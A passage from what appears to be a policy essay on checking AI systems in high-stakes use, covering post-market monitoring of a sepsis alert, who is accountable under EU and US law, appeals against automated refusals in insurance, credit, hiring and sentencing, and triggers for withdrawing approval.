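A predictive tool that has worked well can appear in a routine check to have failed badly. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this problem. When the tool raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was off by about 65% of its true value, although the model had not changed.

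They propose to correct the figures by estimating how much the tool changed the overall rate of bad outcomes:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in the overall rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the nurses lowered the overall rate by 3 percentage points, so the true share is 10% + 3%/10%, or 40%. The hospital can't observe that reduction directly because it sees only the deteriorations that happened, so it has to estimate from other evidence how well the treatment works. If it estimates the reduction at 2 points, it will calculate a share of 30% and may think the tool has become worse.

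The correction worked well in simulations, but it assumes that the hospital has accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can fully test. It also covers only tools that make one prediction per patient or stay, but Epic's model issues a new score every 15 minutes.

Hiding the alerts for a random selection of patients would give a cleaner answer, but Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once staff rely on the tool. This objection is much weaker before launch, when staff don't yet rely on the tool and a hospital can hide every score, as the hospitals in the three-definition study did. The hospital would still need another method for later years.

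The bias can also run the other way. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under the common research definition those orders help to count the patient as septic, so the alert can contribute to its own confirmation. The evaluation of Epic's second version addressed this effect, which was probably small there because the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch and all the hospitals had already used alerts from the first version. The effect could be larger at a hospital introducing its first alert.

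### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace their current checks on AI systems with formal statistical tests. Clinicians usually check performance by hand at irregular intervals, so patients may come to harm before anyone notices a decline. These checks also tend to report only averages. A formal test has error rates specified in advance, and others can repeat it. Dolin and colleagues note that FDA guidelines for medical software already emphasise prospective, statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance.

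Under the proposed procedure, the hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than the tolerance. It then identifies the patients most affected, collects more diagnoses for them and recalibrates the model. One of the tests checks for a change in how errors are distributed across patients, so it can detect a decline in one group even if improvements in others keep the average steady.

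They prefer this to three alternatives. Continual learning updates the model as new data arrive, but it needs frequent diagnoses and gives regulators a model that keeps changing. Bayesian methods estimate the probability that a change has occurred, but they depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods, which track how uncertain the predictions are, make fewer assumptions but tend to react only after performance has declined.

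The argument against irregular manual checks is convincing, but the proposed tests have some weaknesses. The main tests compare two fixed periods, so a hospital that repeated them every week would run into the 93% problem. Dolin and colleagues mention sequential methods but do not work through one. Starting with a test for changed data is also risky because, as they acknowledge, such tests can easily miss changes when there are many variables.

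A more basic problem is that the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the system still works, because the test assumes that performance is acceptable until the data show otherwise. With ten cases a week, the ordinary test above fails to detect a doubled miss rate in 63% of weeks. To obtain proof, a regime should reverse the assumption and require the hospital to collect enough cases to rule out an unacceptable fall in performance. This would make approval harder to keep at small hospitals, which have the fewest cases, but they could no longer pass simply because they had very little data.

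Dolin and colleagues also limit their proposal to predictive models and leave out large language models. Konrad and colleagues count monitoring as present when a deployment has a surveillance plan that is statistically valid by Dolin and colleagues' definition, so the hospital's chat assistant has no established standard to meet.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) proposes scheduled checks for AI agents that employees build themselves. Such an agent can keep producing answers after it loses access to a document or after a connected service changes its format. The checks would test whether the agent's sources are reachable, its tools return the expected fields, its answers to sample questions are acceptable, and a named person still owns it. Levy and Berger tested a prototype checker on only six scenarios, which they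 wrote themselves, so they do not know how many real faults it would find. But such checks need few resources and could catch failures that no test of the underlying model would reveal.

### What device files reveal

A 2024 review that Konrad and colleagues cite examined the documents of 692 AI devices on the FDA's list and found a prospective study for post-market surveillance for 62 of the devices, or 9.0%. Dolin and colleagues say the same 9% had a surveillance plan, which is a weaker claim because a company can write a plan without carrying out a study.

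The review is reasonable evidence that the public files did not routinely include monitoring. It can't show how many devices were monitored, because a manufacturer may collect data without mentioning it in those documents, or may promise a study and never finish it. Konrad and colleagues say that the missing plans would block authorisation under their rule. Applying the rule to these files would mean refusing 630 devices, some of which may have good monitoring that the documents omit. To find out, a regulator would have to ask manufacturers for results from devices already in use, including how many cases they checked and how they established the correct answers.

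### Crash reports and the EU's monitoring duty

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration orders manufacturers and operators to report specified crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, in which a person must keep supervising the car. The current order took effect on 16 June 2025. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems to set up their own post-market monitoring and analyse performance throughout a system's life. Because the duty covers only high-risk systems, most of its practical effect must wait until the rules for those systems apply, on dates postponed to 2027 and 2028.

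An advantage of crash reporting is that a crash is usually hard to dispute. Nobody needs to choose between three definitions, and a successful warning doesn't make the system look worse. But the agency also needs the distance driven to turn a count of crashes into a crash rate. If a company normally reports four crashes a month and then reports eight, its software may have deteriorated, or it may have put twice as many cars on the road. Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision, and they reveal a problem only after somebody has crashed.

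A similar duty to report incidents would probably not have exposed the problem with Epic's first sepsis model. A patient whose sepsis the model missed looks much like any other patient with sepsis, so staff would have had no obvious incident to report. Wong and colleagues found the problem by comparing thousands of the model's scores with patients' diagnoses.

Article 72 suits this kind of failure better because it requires providers to look for patterns, not only accidents. However, a provider can analyse only the data it receives. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, point out that the companies that host a model, those that build products on it, the users and the people affected each hold different information. With a sepsis alert, for example, the vendor knows how the model works, but the hospital has the diagnoses. A vendor that pools data from many hospitals may also overlook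 a decline in performance at one of them.

The larger weakness is that the provider monitors itself. Even if Epic had monitored its first model every week, using its original definition of sepsis, it might well have kept reporting an AUC of about 0.8 while the model missed most of the cases that Wong and colleagues counted. To catch that failure, an independent evaluator would have had to approve the definition of a correct answer and check a sample of the diagnoses.

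## Naming who is responsible

A monitoring result has no effect until somebody acts on it. The University of Michigan's hospital kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after its weakness became known. The hospital may have had good reasons, but a regime that made somebody responsible would at least have required that person to state them.

A warning leads to a repair only if someone receives it, has the power to act on it, and stands to lose something by ignoring it. A vendor's release note may go to the purchasing department and never reach the pharmacist who could have tested the change. A nurse who notices bad alerts usually can't turn them off, and the committee with the power to do so may lose nothing by waiting.

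Spreading a loss across several organisations weakens each one's incentive to prevent it. Suppose a check costs €50,000 and would prevent harm worth €120,000. If a developer, a vendor and a hospital each expect to bear a third of the harm, the check saves each of them only €40,000, so none will pay for it alone. They could split the cost, but only if they know about the risk and can agree. If the hospital instead expects to bear the full €120,000, it will buy the check or pay the vendor to do it.

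### One wrong dose

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's assistant tells it to keep answers under 100 words, as in the earlier example. A doctor asks about an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease. The assistant gives the standard dose and leaves out the warning to reduce it, a pharmacist approves the answer, and the drug injures the patient.

| Party | What it contributed | Whom it can blame |
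|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A general model that drops warnings when told to be brief | The vendor, for writing that instruction into a medical product |
| Vendor, which built the assistant on the model (the integrator) | An edit that it released without testing doses | The developer, for the model's error, and the hospital, which had agreed to check every answer |
| Hospital (the deployer) | A workload that left too little time for checking | The vendor, for not announcing the edit, and the pharmacist, for approving the answer |
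| Pharmacist (the human reviewer) | An approval given without opening the kidney results | The hospital, for the workload, and the vendor, for removing a warning she relied on |

All of these excuses could be true. The patient would have to find out what happened inside three organisations before knowing whom to sue. Meanwhile the assistant might keep giving the same answer, because each party can reasonably expect another to fix it.

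### The deployer of record

Konrad and colleagues would require every deployment to have a deployer of record, a "primary accountable actor". This settles in advance who must respond to a warning. The other parties, including the vendor and the developer, would keep duties that match their roles.

The paper is less clear about which party to name. It assigns the duties to whoever integrates a model into a consequential workflow, but in this example the vendor built the product and the hospital brought it onto the wards, so either could count as the integrator. The hospital is probably the better choice, because it decides which patients the tool affects, sees what happens to them, and can stop using it the same day. It should have to answer the patient's complaint even while it argues with the vendor over who ultimately pays.

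But the hospital cannot see or repair the system prompt. The vendor should therefore have its own duty to test the assembled product and announce edits before release, and the developer should have to disclose known weaknesses and changes to the model. Without those duties, a small hospital could be legally responsible for faults it cannot find and has too little bargaining power to ask about.

Naming one organisation per deployment works less well when AI agents from different organisations deal with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), warns that these interactions can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. A hospital's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent might each follow their approved rules and still agree on an order for far too much of a drug. If both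 agents run on a shared platform, its operator could be responsible for the interaction, but on the open internet there may be no such operator.

### Providers and deployers in EU law

The EU's AI Act divides the duties and makes no single party responsible overall. The provider must make a high-risk system meet the Act's requirements before sale and monitor it afterwards. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. None of the high-risk duties apply yet.

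A deployer can also become a provider, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the provider's duties. It is less clear whether the company takes on those duties when one manager pastes forty CVs into the email assistant to rank them.

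The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Amendments made in July 2026 specify that this help includes technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and a company that ignores the sentence takes on the provider's duties without getting the documentation.

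This division gives each task to a party that can perform it. A deployer of record would add a party that must act while the others dispute whose task went wrong. The division may also discourage repairs. If the hospital adds a kidney warning to the assistant's prompt, it may worry that this counts as a substantial modification and makes it the system's provider, so leaving the bad prompt alone could look safer. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is divided between companies.

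### Compensation for defective products

The injured patient needs national liability law to get compensation, because the AI Act's duties do not provide it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) rewrites part of that law. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. After a correction in May 2026, the text covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules.

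Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, a deadline that Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) repeated in November. As of June, only Hungary had done so and ten others had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Delay matters because a directive alone does not give one private party a claim against another.

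Several of the new rules weaken the excuses in the table. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. The vendor cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing to the pharmacist's mistake or to a clause in a contract. It also cannot avoid liability by showing that the product was sound when sold if its own later update caused the defect. If the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, which could help a patient if an alert missed her sepsis.

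But the Directive leaves large gaps. It does not normally apply to a hospital that only uses a product, so the hospital, which is the most suitable deployer of record, would be liable only under other national law. The Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. If a system wrongly refuses someone a job or a loan, that person cannot use the Directive to recover the lost income.

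The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her reply does not address compensation, which is still largely left to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

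### An airline and a hiring platform

Courts have started to assign responsibility under existing law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline's chatbot had told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal held it responsible for all the information on its website.

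The airline's customer did not have to prove who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong, which is the main benefit of making one organisation responsible for a deployment. But the decision concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts, and the case was relatively easy because the airline had put the chatbot on its own site.

Responsibility is harder to assign in *Mobley v. Workday* because the employers and the software company are separate. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruiting platform, and every employer rejected him. *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, in Financial Express, reports that one rejection came at about 1:30 on a weekend morning and made him suspect that no person had read his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed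 him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

Workday denies the allegations. It told ITPro that its customers keep full control of hiring (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*), which is much like the vendor's excuse in the table. On 22 June 2026 Lin largely refused to dismiss the amended complaint (Black Enterprise, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, 2026). Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress that the order does not decide the merits, and more than three years after Mobley sued, the court had still not ruled on whether the software discriminates.

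At that pace, a lawsuit can't serve as an alarm, although the prospect of one may make companies more careful. Suing the vendor has one clear advantage, which is that Workday may be able to see a pattern across all employers' rejections, while each employer sees only its own. If a regime made only employers responsible, nobody might have a duty to look for that pattern.

### A reviewer in name only

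When asked who is responsible, organisations can also name someone who could not have prevented the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

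In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she had been looking at her phone. But the US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. Punishing the driver did not correct either problem.

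The hospital's pharmacist is in an even weaker position. If she has to approve 400 answers in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each. If checking a dose against kidney results takes four minutes, she can properly check 120 answers, and the other 280 go out with her approval anyway.

This arrangement would pass the test that Konrad and colleagues propose, because the record contains an identifiable party. But a regime can identify who is responsible and still be weak in other ways. In grading existing regimes, Konrad and colleagues give criminal justice the top grade for accountability and the bottom grade for checks, monitoring, contestability and revocation. The judge is clearly responsible for the sentence, but a judge who considers a proprietary risk score may have no way to tell whether the score is wrong.

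Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A verification regime could require better evidence that overseers meet these requirements.

| What the regime needs to know | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
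|---|---|---|
| Do warnings reach the responsible person? | An email address | A test warning on a Sunday night, with the response timed |
| Can that person act? | A job title | Past decisions to reject an answer or pause the tool, or a drill |
| Does the reviewer have enough time and information? | A training certificate | Answers per shift, and the share of planted errors that the reviewer catches |
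| Does the approval cover the system in use? | A signature | A signature that cites the content hash of the tested system and postdates the test |
| Would the organisation bear the cost of a failure? | A promise in a contract | Insurance or sufficient assets |

Planted errors are the most informative of these checks. If the pharmacist catches only 12 of 40, her approval is a weak safeguard, however qualified she is. The hospital would have to remove the planted errors before they reached a patient, and if she scores low, it should examine her workload before blaming her.

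The row on approval draws on Azarang, who grades software pipelines by what they require before a release. Near the bottom of the scale, an authorised person can approve the release without evidence. At the top, the approval refers to the exact system that passed the tests. Azarang also wants to confirm that the approval came after the evidence, but acknowledges that this cannot show whether the approver read it.

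The responsible organisation also has to keep enough records to explain an old decision. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) reports an experiment on credit data in which a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to turn a refusal into an approval. An auditor with only the new model could not have reproduced the original refusal, and Han points out that a bank's examiner may ask about a refusal six months later. The experiment does not show how often a refresh changes the outcome for real borrowers.

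Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Under the product liability rules, an injured person may have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, generally up to ten years after the product reached the market. A hospital could therefore lawfully delete the logs long before a patient needs them, unless medical-records law requires it to keep them. For consequential uses, it would make more sense to keep the logs for as long as somebody can bring a claim.

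### Models that anyone can download

Critics object that open models make all of this unenforceable. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, alter and run them, and the developer cannot see who does so or take the copies back. Konrad and colleagues reply that the duties belong to whoever puts the model to consequential use. They concede that enforcement is harder, but argue that being able to download a model does not give someone permission to use it for any purpose.

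The reply is convincing for hospitals, banks and employers, which a regulator can find and penalise whichever model they use. A hospital that runs a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers also cannot blame the developer for an overnight change. The European Parliament and Council took a similar approach by exempting free and open-source software from product liability when it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable if the software makes the product defective.

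Requiring a deployer of record does little about an anonymous person who alters a model to commit fraud, because that person will not register. Approval schemes have the same problem with anyone who ignores them, so such fraud is mostly a matter for the police.

A fault in the open model itself is more troubling. Suppose 300 hospitals have built tools on the same model, and one finds that the model miscalculates doses. Each hospital is responsible for its own tool, but none has to warn the others, and the developer may have no list of users. EU rules leave a related gap when somebody modifies a general-purpose model too little to create a new one. Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must make sure that the modification complies, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

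A register of the model version behind each consequential deployment would let a regulator pass one hospital's warning to other hospitals using the same version. The register would need to include closed models too, because a hospital that buys a finished assistant may not know which model it runs on.

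## Giving affected people a way to contest decisions

Contestability is the chance to obtain reasons for a decision and have it reviewed. It is partly a right, since people should be able to challenge a decision that deprives them of a job, a loan or medical treatment even if the system behind it is usually correct. It is also a way to find errors that tests and monitoring miss, because the first person to notice a fault may be the one it harmed. If an appeals office corrects one patient's case and tells nobody else, the regulator can't use that case to warn other hospitals.

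### From notice to feedback

An appeal depends on five steps.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person learns that a system contributed to the decision | The family in the sepsis example never hear that there was a score |
| Reasons | The person learns why, in enough detail to respond | An insurer sends everybody the same letter |
| Access to the record | The person can see and correct the information used | A vendor treats the calculation as a trade secret |
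| Review | Someone with the power to change the outcome looks at the case afresh | The reviewer sees the system's answer first and approves it |
| Feedback | The result reaches whoever monitors the system | Staff fix each case separately and nobody counts them |

In April 2026 a US appeals court ruled for a patient whose insurer, UnitedHealthcare, had refused to pay a $59,000 surgical bill. She could appeal the refusal, but according to Bloomberg Tax's *UnitedHealthcare Owes Fees, Penalties for Wrongly Denied Claim* (2026), the court criticised a "stream of cookie-cutter denial letters" that never clearly explained what information she could send to have the claim reconsidered.

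An appeals process loses people at each step, and these losses multiply. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 80% of them learn that they can appeal. If half of those spot the mistake from the reasons given, 40% of those appeal, and the reviewer corrects 90% of the appealed decisions, the process fixes 144 of the 1,000 errors. A perfect reviewer would raise this to only 160. Clearer reasons that let 75% of those who know they can appeal spot the mistake would raise it to 216.

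### What people can notice

Affected people are good at spotting factual errors about themselves. An applicant whose credit file lists somebody else's debt will recognise the error, while a tester would see nothing odd. People are much worse at spotting a bad model, because each sees only one decision. They also rarely appeal mistakes in their favour, so appeals reveal wrongful refusals but almost no wrongful approvals.

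A single complaint can still expose a fault that affects many people. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes an insurer that refused to pay $668 for a cancer patient's radiotherapy because its system had misread the dates of an approval. After the clinic sent a screenshot of the approval, the insurer paid and corrected the system. Another insurer refused a $108 claim for physical therapy because its system was badly programmed. It found the fault only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then reported that the fault might have affected 163 other claims.

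These cases give some support to Konrad and colleagues' claim that affected people detect errors that evaluators miss. But the faults were in ordinary claims software, and the complaint came from a clinic that was owed money, not from a patient.

### Four million refusals

Published data on Medicare Advantage show how much appeals reveal. In this US programme, private insurers cover about 33 million people, most of them over 65. The insurers receive a fixed sum per member, so they can save money by refusing care. Almost all members need the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the published figures do not report those decisions separately.

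Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

It is tempting to conclude that about four in five refusals were wrong. But nobody reviewed the 88.5% that went unappealed. Let *u* be the share of those that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected an error and every unsuccessful one confirmed a correct refusal, the error rate among all refusals is

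0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *u* = 9.3% + 0.885 × *u*

If 5% of the unappealed refusals were wrong, the overall error rate is about 14%, and if half were wrong, it is about 54%. The published figures are compatible with any overall rate from 9% to 98%.

People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. However, some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal. A reversal also does not prove the original refusal was a mistake. KFF notes that the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later.

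A lawsuit against UnitedHealth shows that a reversal rate can mislead when few people appeal. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used an AI model, nH Predict, with a "90% error rate" to refuse care to elderly patients, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. DistilINFO, a health-industry news site, says the 90% is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. If that is correct, the known errors are about 0.18% of all refusals, and the error rate among the 99.8% that were not appealed is unknown. A 90% reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate.

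The plaintiffs had to sue to get access to the insurer's records. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the court allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence about the tool in 2026 because the plan documents had promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September, nearly three years after the case began.

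### Checking the refusals that nobody appealed

To learn the error rate, somebody has to review a random sample of all refusals. HHS OIG did this for refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked 247 refusals of advance approval, and doctors examined the medical records for some of them. An estimated 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. HHS OIG had earlier found that insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals that people appealed from 2014 to 2016.

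Within three months, the insurers had reversed some of their wrongful refusals of valid requests, mostly after appeals. These reversed refusals made up 3% of all refusals, and wrongful refusals that still stood made up another 10%. Every wrongful refusal in the sample that somebody appealed was overturned, but most people with a good case never reached the reviewers, so the reviewers were evidently not the main problem.

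The sample also suggests that some reversals do not correct a mistake. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and won more than eight in ten of those, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all refusals. That is twice the 3% that the inspector general counted as wrongful and reversed. Late paperwork may explain some of the difference, but 3% of 247 is only about seven cases, and the two figures cover different periods and insurers.

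A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the original decisions were good or that the appeals process was poor. Medicare Advantage insurers decide the first appeal themselves, although an outside reviewer must then examine the refusals they uphold. PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care, reports that in June 2024 insurers overturned 95% of appealed refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* reports that the figure for rehabilitation facilities was 43%, ranging from 14% to 86% across insurers. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that the investigators could not tell from these data how many refusals were inappropriate.

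Even a successful appeal may come late. Patients waiting for a decision about rehabilitation or long-term hospital care often spend another five or six days in hospital, where they risk infections and falls. One cancer patient in the 2019 sample waited five weeks for a scan that the insurer should have approved immediately.

Since 2026 these insurers have had to publish their own refusal and appeal figures, but Healthcare Dive reports that they only have to give percentages. A reversal rate of 100% could describe two appeals or 20,000. Konrad and colleagues would count contestability as present if a deployment has a documented route of appeal with measured response times and outcomes. A regime should also require the number of decisions, the share that people appealed, and the result of checking a random sample of those they didn't. Reviewing 300 unappealed refusals would be enough to estimate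 an error rate of 13% to within about four percentage points, and would cost little compared with the statistical monitoring described earlier.

### Credit, hiring and sentencing

Three American arrangements each provide different parts of an appeal.

| | Refusal of credit | Hiring tools in New York City | Risk scores in Wisconsin sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | After the refusal | Before the employer uses the tool | In the report that the judge receives |
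| Reasons | Specific reasons for the refusal | None for an individual rejection | A score, with written cautions |
| Access to the record | The credit report, but not the model | A public summary of the bias audit | The defendant's answers and criminal history, but not the formula |
| Review | The credit bureau must check disputed entries, but the lender need not decide again | None | The judge can disregard the score, and a higher court can review the sentence |
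| Feedback | No published appeal results | Complaints to a city agency | None required |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Telling an applicant that she missed the lender's qualifying score is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular stating that this duty applies equally when lenders use complex algorithms, but it withdrew the circular in May 2025. The duty still stands, but the withdrawal removed a clear official statement that a lender cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse.

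A lender can find useful reasons for a loan refusal without understanding the model's internals. It can change one input at a time until the refusal becomes an approval, and then tell the applicant, for example, that she would have qualified with $2,000 less debt. If that debt is not hers, she knows what to dispute. But this method does not show whether the model's standard is sensible, and the same refusal may have several such explanations.

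Konrad and colleagues give credit decisions their top grade for contestability. This seems generous, since the law guarantees reasons but not a new decision. By their own measure, the people running a regime should also know the outcomes of appeals, and they acknowledge that the public usually cannot see how often appeals against credit decisions succeed.

### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8.

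An impact ratio does not show whether the tool treated a particular person correctly. If the software misreads CVs laid out in two columns and rejects a tenth of both men and women for that reason, the ratio is still 1. A rejected candidate could expose the fault by asking what the software had read, but the law gives her no right to ask. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer one.

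Even existing duties are hard to enforce. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 and notices for 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

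DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' bias audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. Until it handles complaints better, a small number of them is very weak evidence that the hiring tools work well.

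### A secret score in court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged his sentencing court's use of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written cautions, including a warning that the vendor keeps its method secret. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the score's accuracy because it was based on public records and his own answers.

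Letting people check the answers behind a score may not be enough. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in his assessment but couldn't show how much it had raised the score, because the vendor would not reveal how the tool weighted each answer. A regime could require the vendor to rerun the calculation with the corrected answer, which would show the effect of the mistake without publishing the formula.

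A defendant in this system has a judge, usually a lawyer, and a higher court, which is far more than a rejected job applicant gets, but none of them can properly examine the score. An appeal can correct a wrong answer on a form, but no single defendant could have discovered that the tool adds little. That takes a study like Dressel and Farid's from 2018, which Konrad and colleagues cite. It used the records of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to show that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than a simple formula with two inputs.

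### When there is no decision to appeal

When an automated vehicle passes too close to a pedestrian, she has no decision to overturn and may not know who operates the car. Konrad and colleagues give autonomous systems their lowest grade for contestability because pedestrians, passengers and local communities have so little recourse. If every approval required a way for individuals to appeal, no automated vehicle could be approved, however safely it drove. Konrad and colleagues apply the conditions to high-stakes uses but do not explain what an appeal would mean on a public street.

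Whatever replaces the appeal should serve the same purposes. A pedestrian still has an interest in being heard and, if a self-driving car hits her, in compensation. The regulator still needs her information, since crash reports leave out near misses. A suitable replacement would be a public channel for reporting incidents, with a visible number on each car so that people can identify it. The operator would have to preserve the recording, reply within a fixed time and send the report to the road-safety agency, which could investigate without the operator's consent. The city could also demand a review on behalf of residents, because a problem such as cars repeatedly blocking a fire station may not injure any one person.

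This channel would have the same statistical weakness as appeals. The number of reports might double because driving got worse or because a newspaper printed the telephone number, so the agency would also need to check a random sample of recordings.

The exception also needs a limit, or companies will claim that their tools only rank or advise and don't make decisions. An individual route of appeal should be compulsory whenever a system produces an output about an identifiable person that may change how someone treats them. CV rankings and sepsis scores both meet this test.

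For the sepsis score, though, an appeal after the event is too late to help the patient. Martha's Rule, which England's health service began to introduce in 2024 after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis, lets patients and families request an urgent review by a different clinical team. A family can use it without knowing that a score exists. If the hospital also records what the alert showed at the time of each request, it can find some of the cases the score missed while they can still be treated.

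## Withdrawing approval

The quality committee in the sepsis example disliked the number of missed cases, but the alert stayed on because nobody had agreed what number would justify turning it off. The hospital had paid for tests and monitoring, yet a fault it knew about could still harm patients. Konrad and colleagues write that full auditing without a revocation trigger "leaves no path to act when evidence accumulates". They count a deployment as having revocation if its documents state the thresholds, the incidents that require action, who decides, and how long that person has.

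The hospital should settle these points before launch, because bad results are easy to explain away afterwards. By then it has paid for the alert and trained its staff, and the committee can find reasons to keep waiting. The vendor may also object to the definition of sepsis, as Epic did when outside researchers criticised its first model. Before launch, neither side knows which definition will favour it.

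### One trigger in full

Suppose again that the hospital confirms ten cases of sepsis a week and the alert normally misses 20% of them. A hypothetical rule might look like this.

| Part | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The alert missed 15 or more of the 50 cases in a batch |
| Minimum sample | 50 confirmed cases; if a batch takes longer than ten weeks, the hospital treats that as a breach |
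| Decision-maker | The chief nursing officer, or a named deputy when she is away |
| Restrict | Within 24 hours of a breach, nurses start screening every patient on the approved wards by hand as well |
| Suspend | The hospital switches the alert off after 14 days without a tested repair, or at once if it missed 25 of the 50 |
| Withdraw | After 90 days of suspension the approval ends, and the vendor has to apply again |
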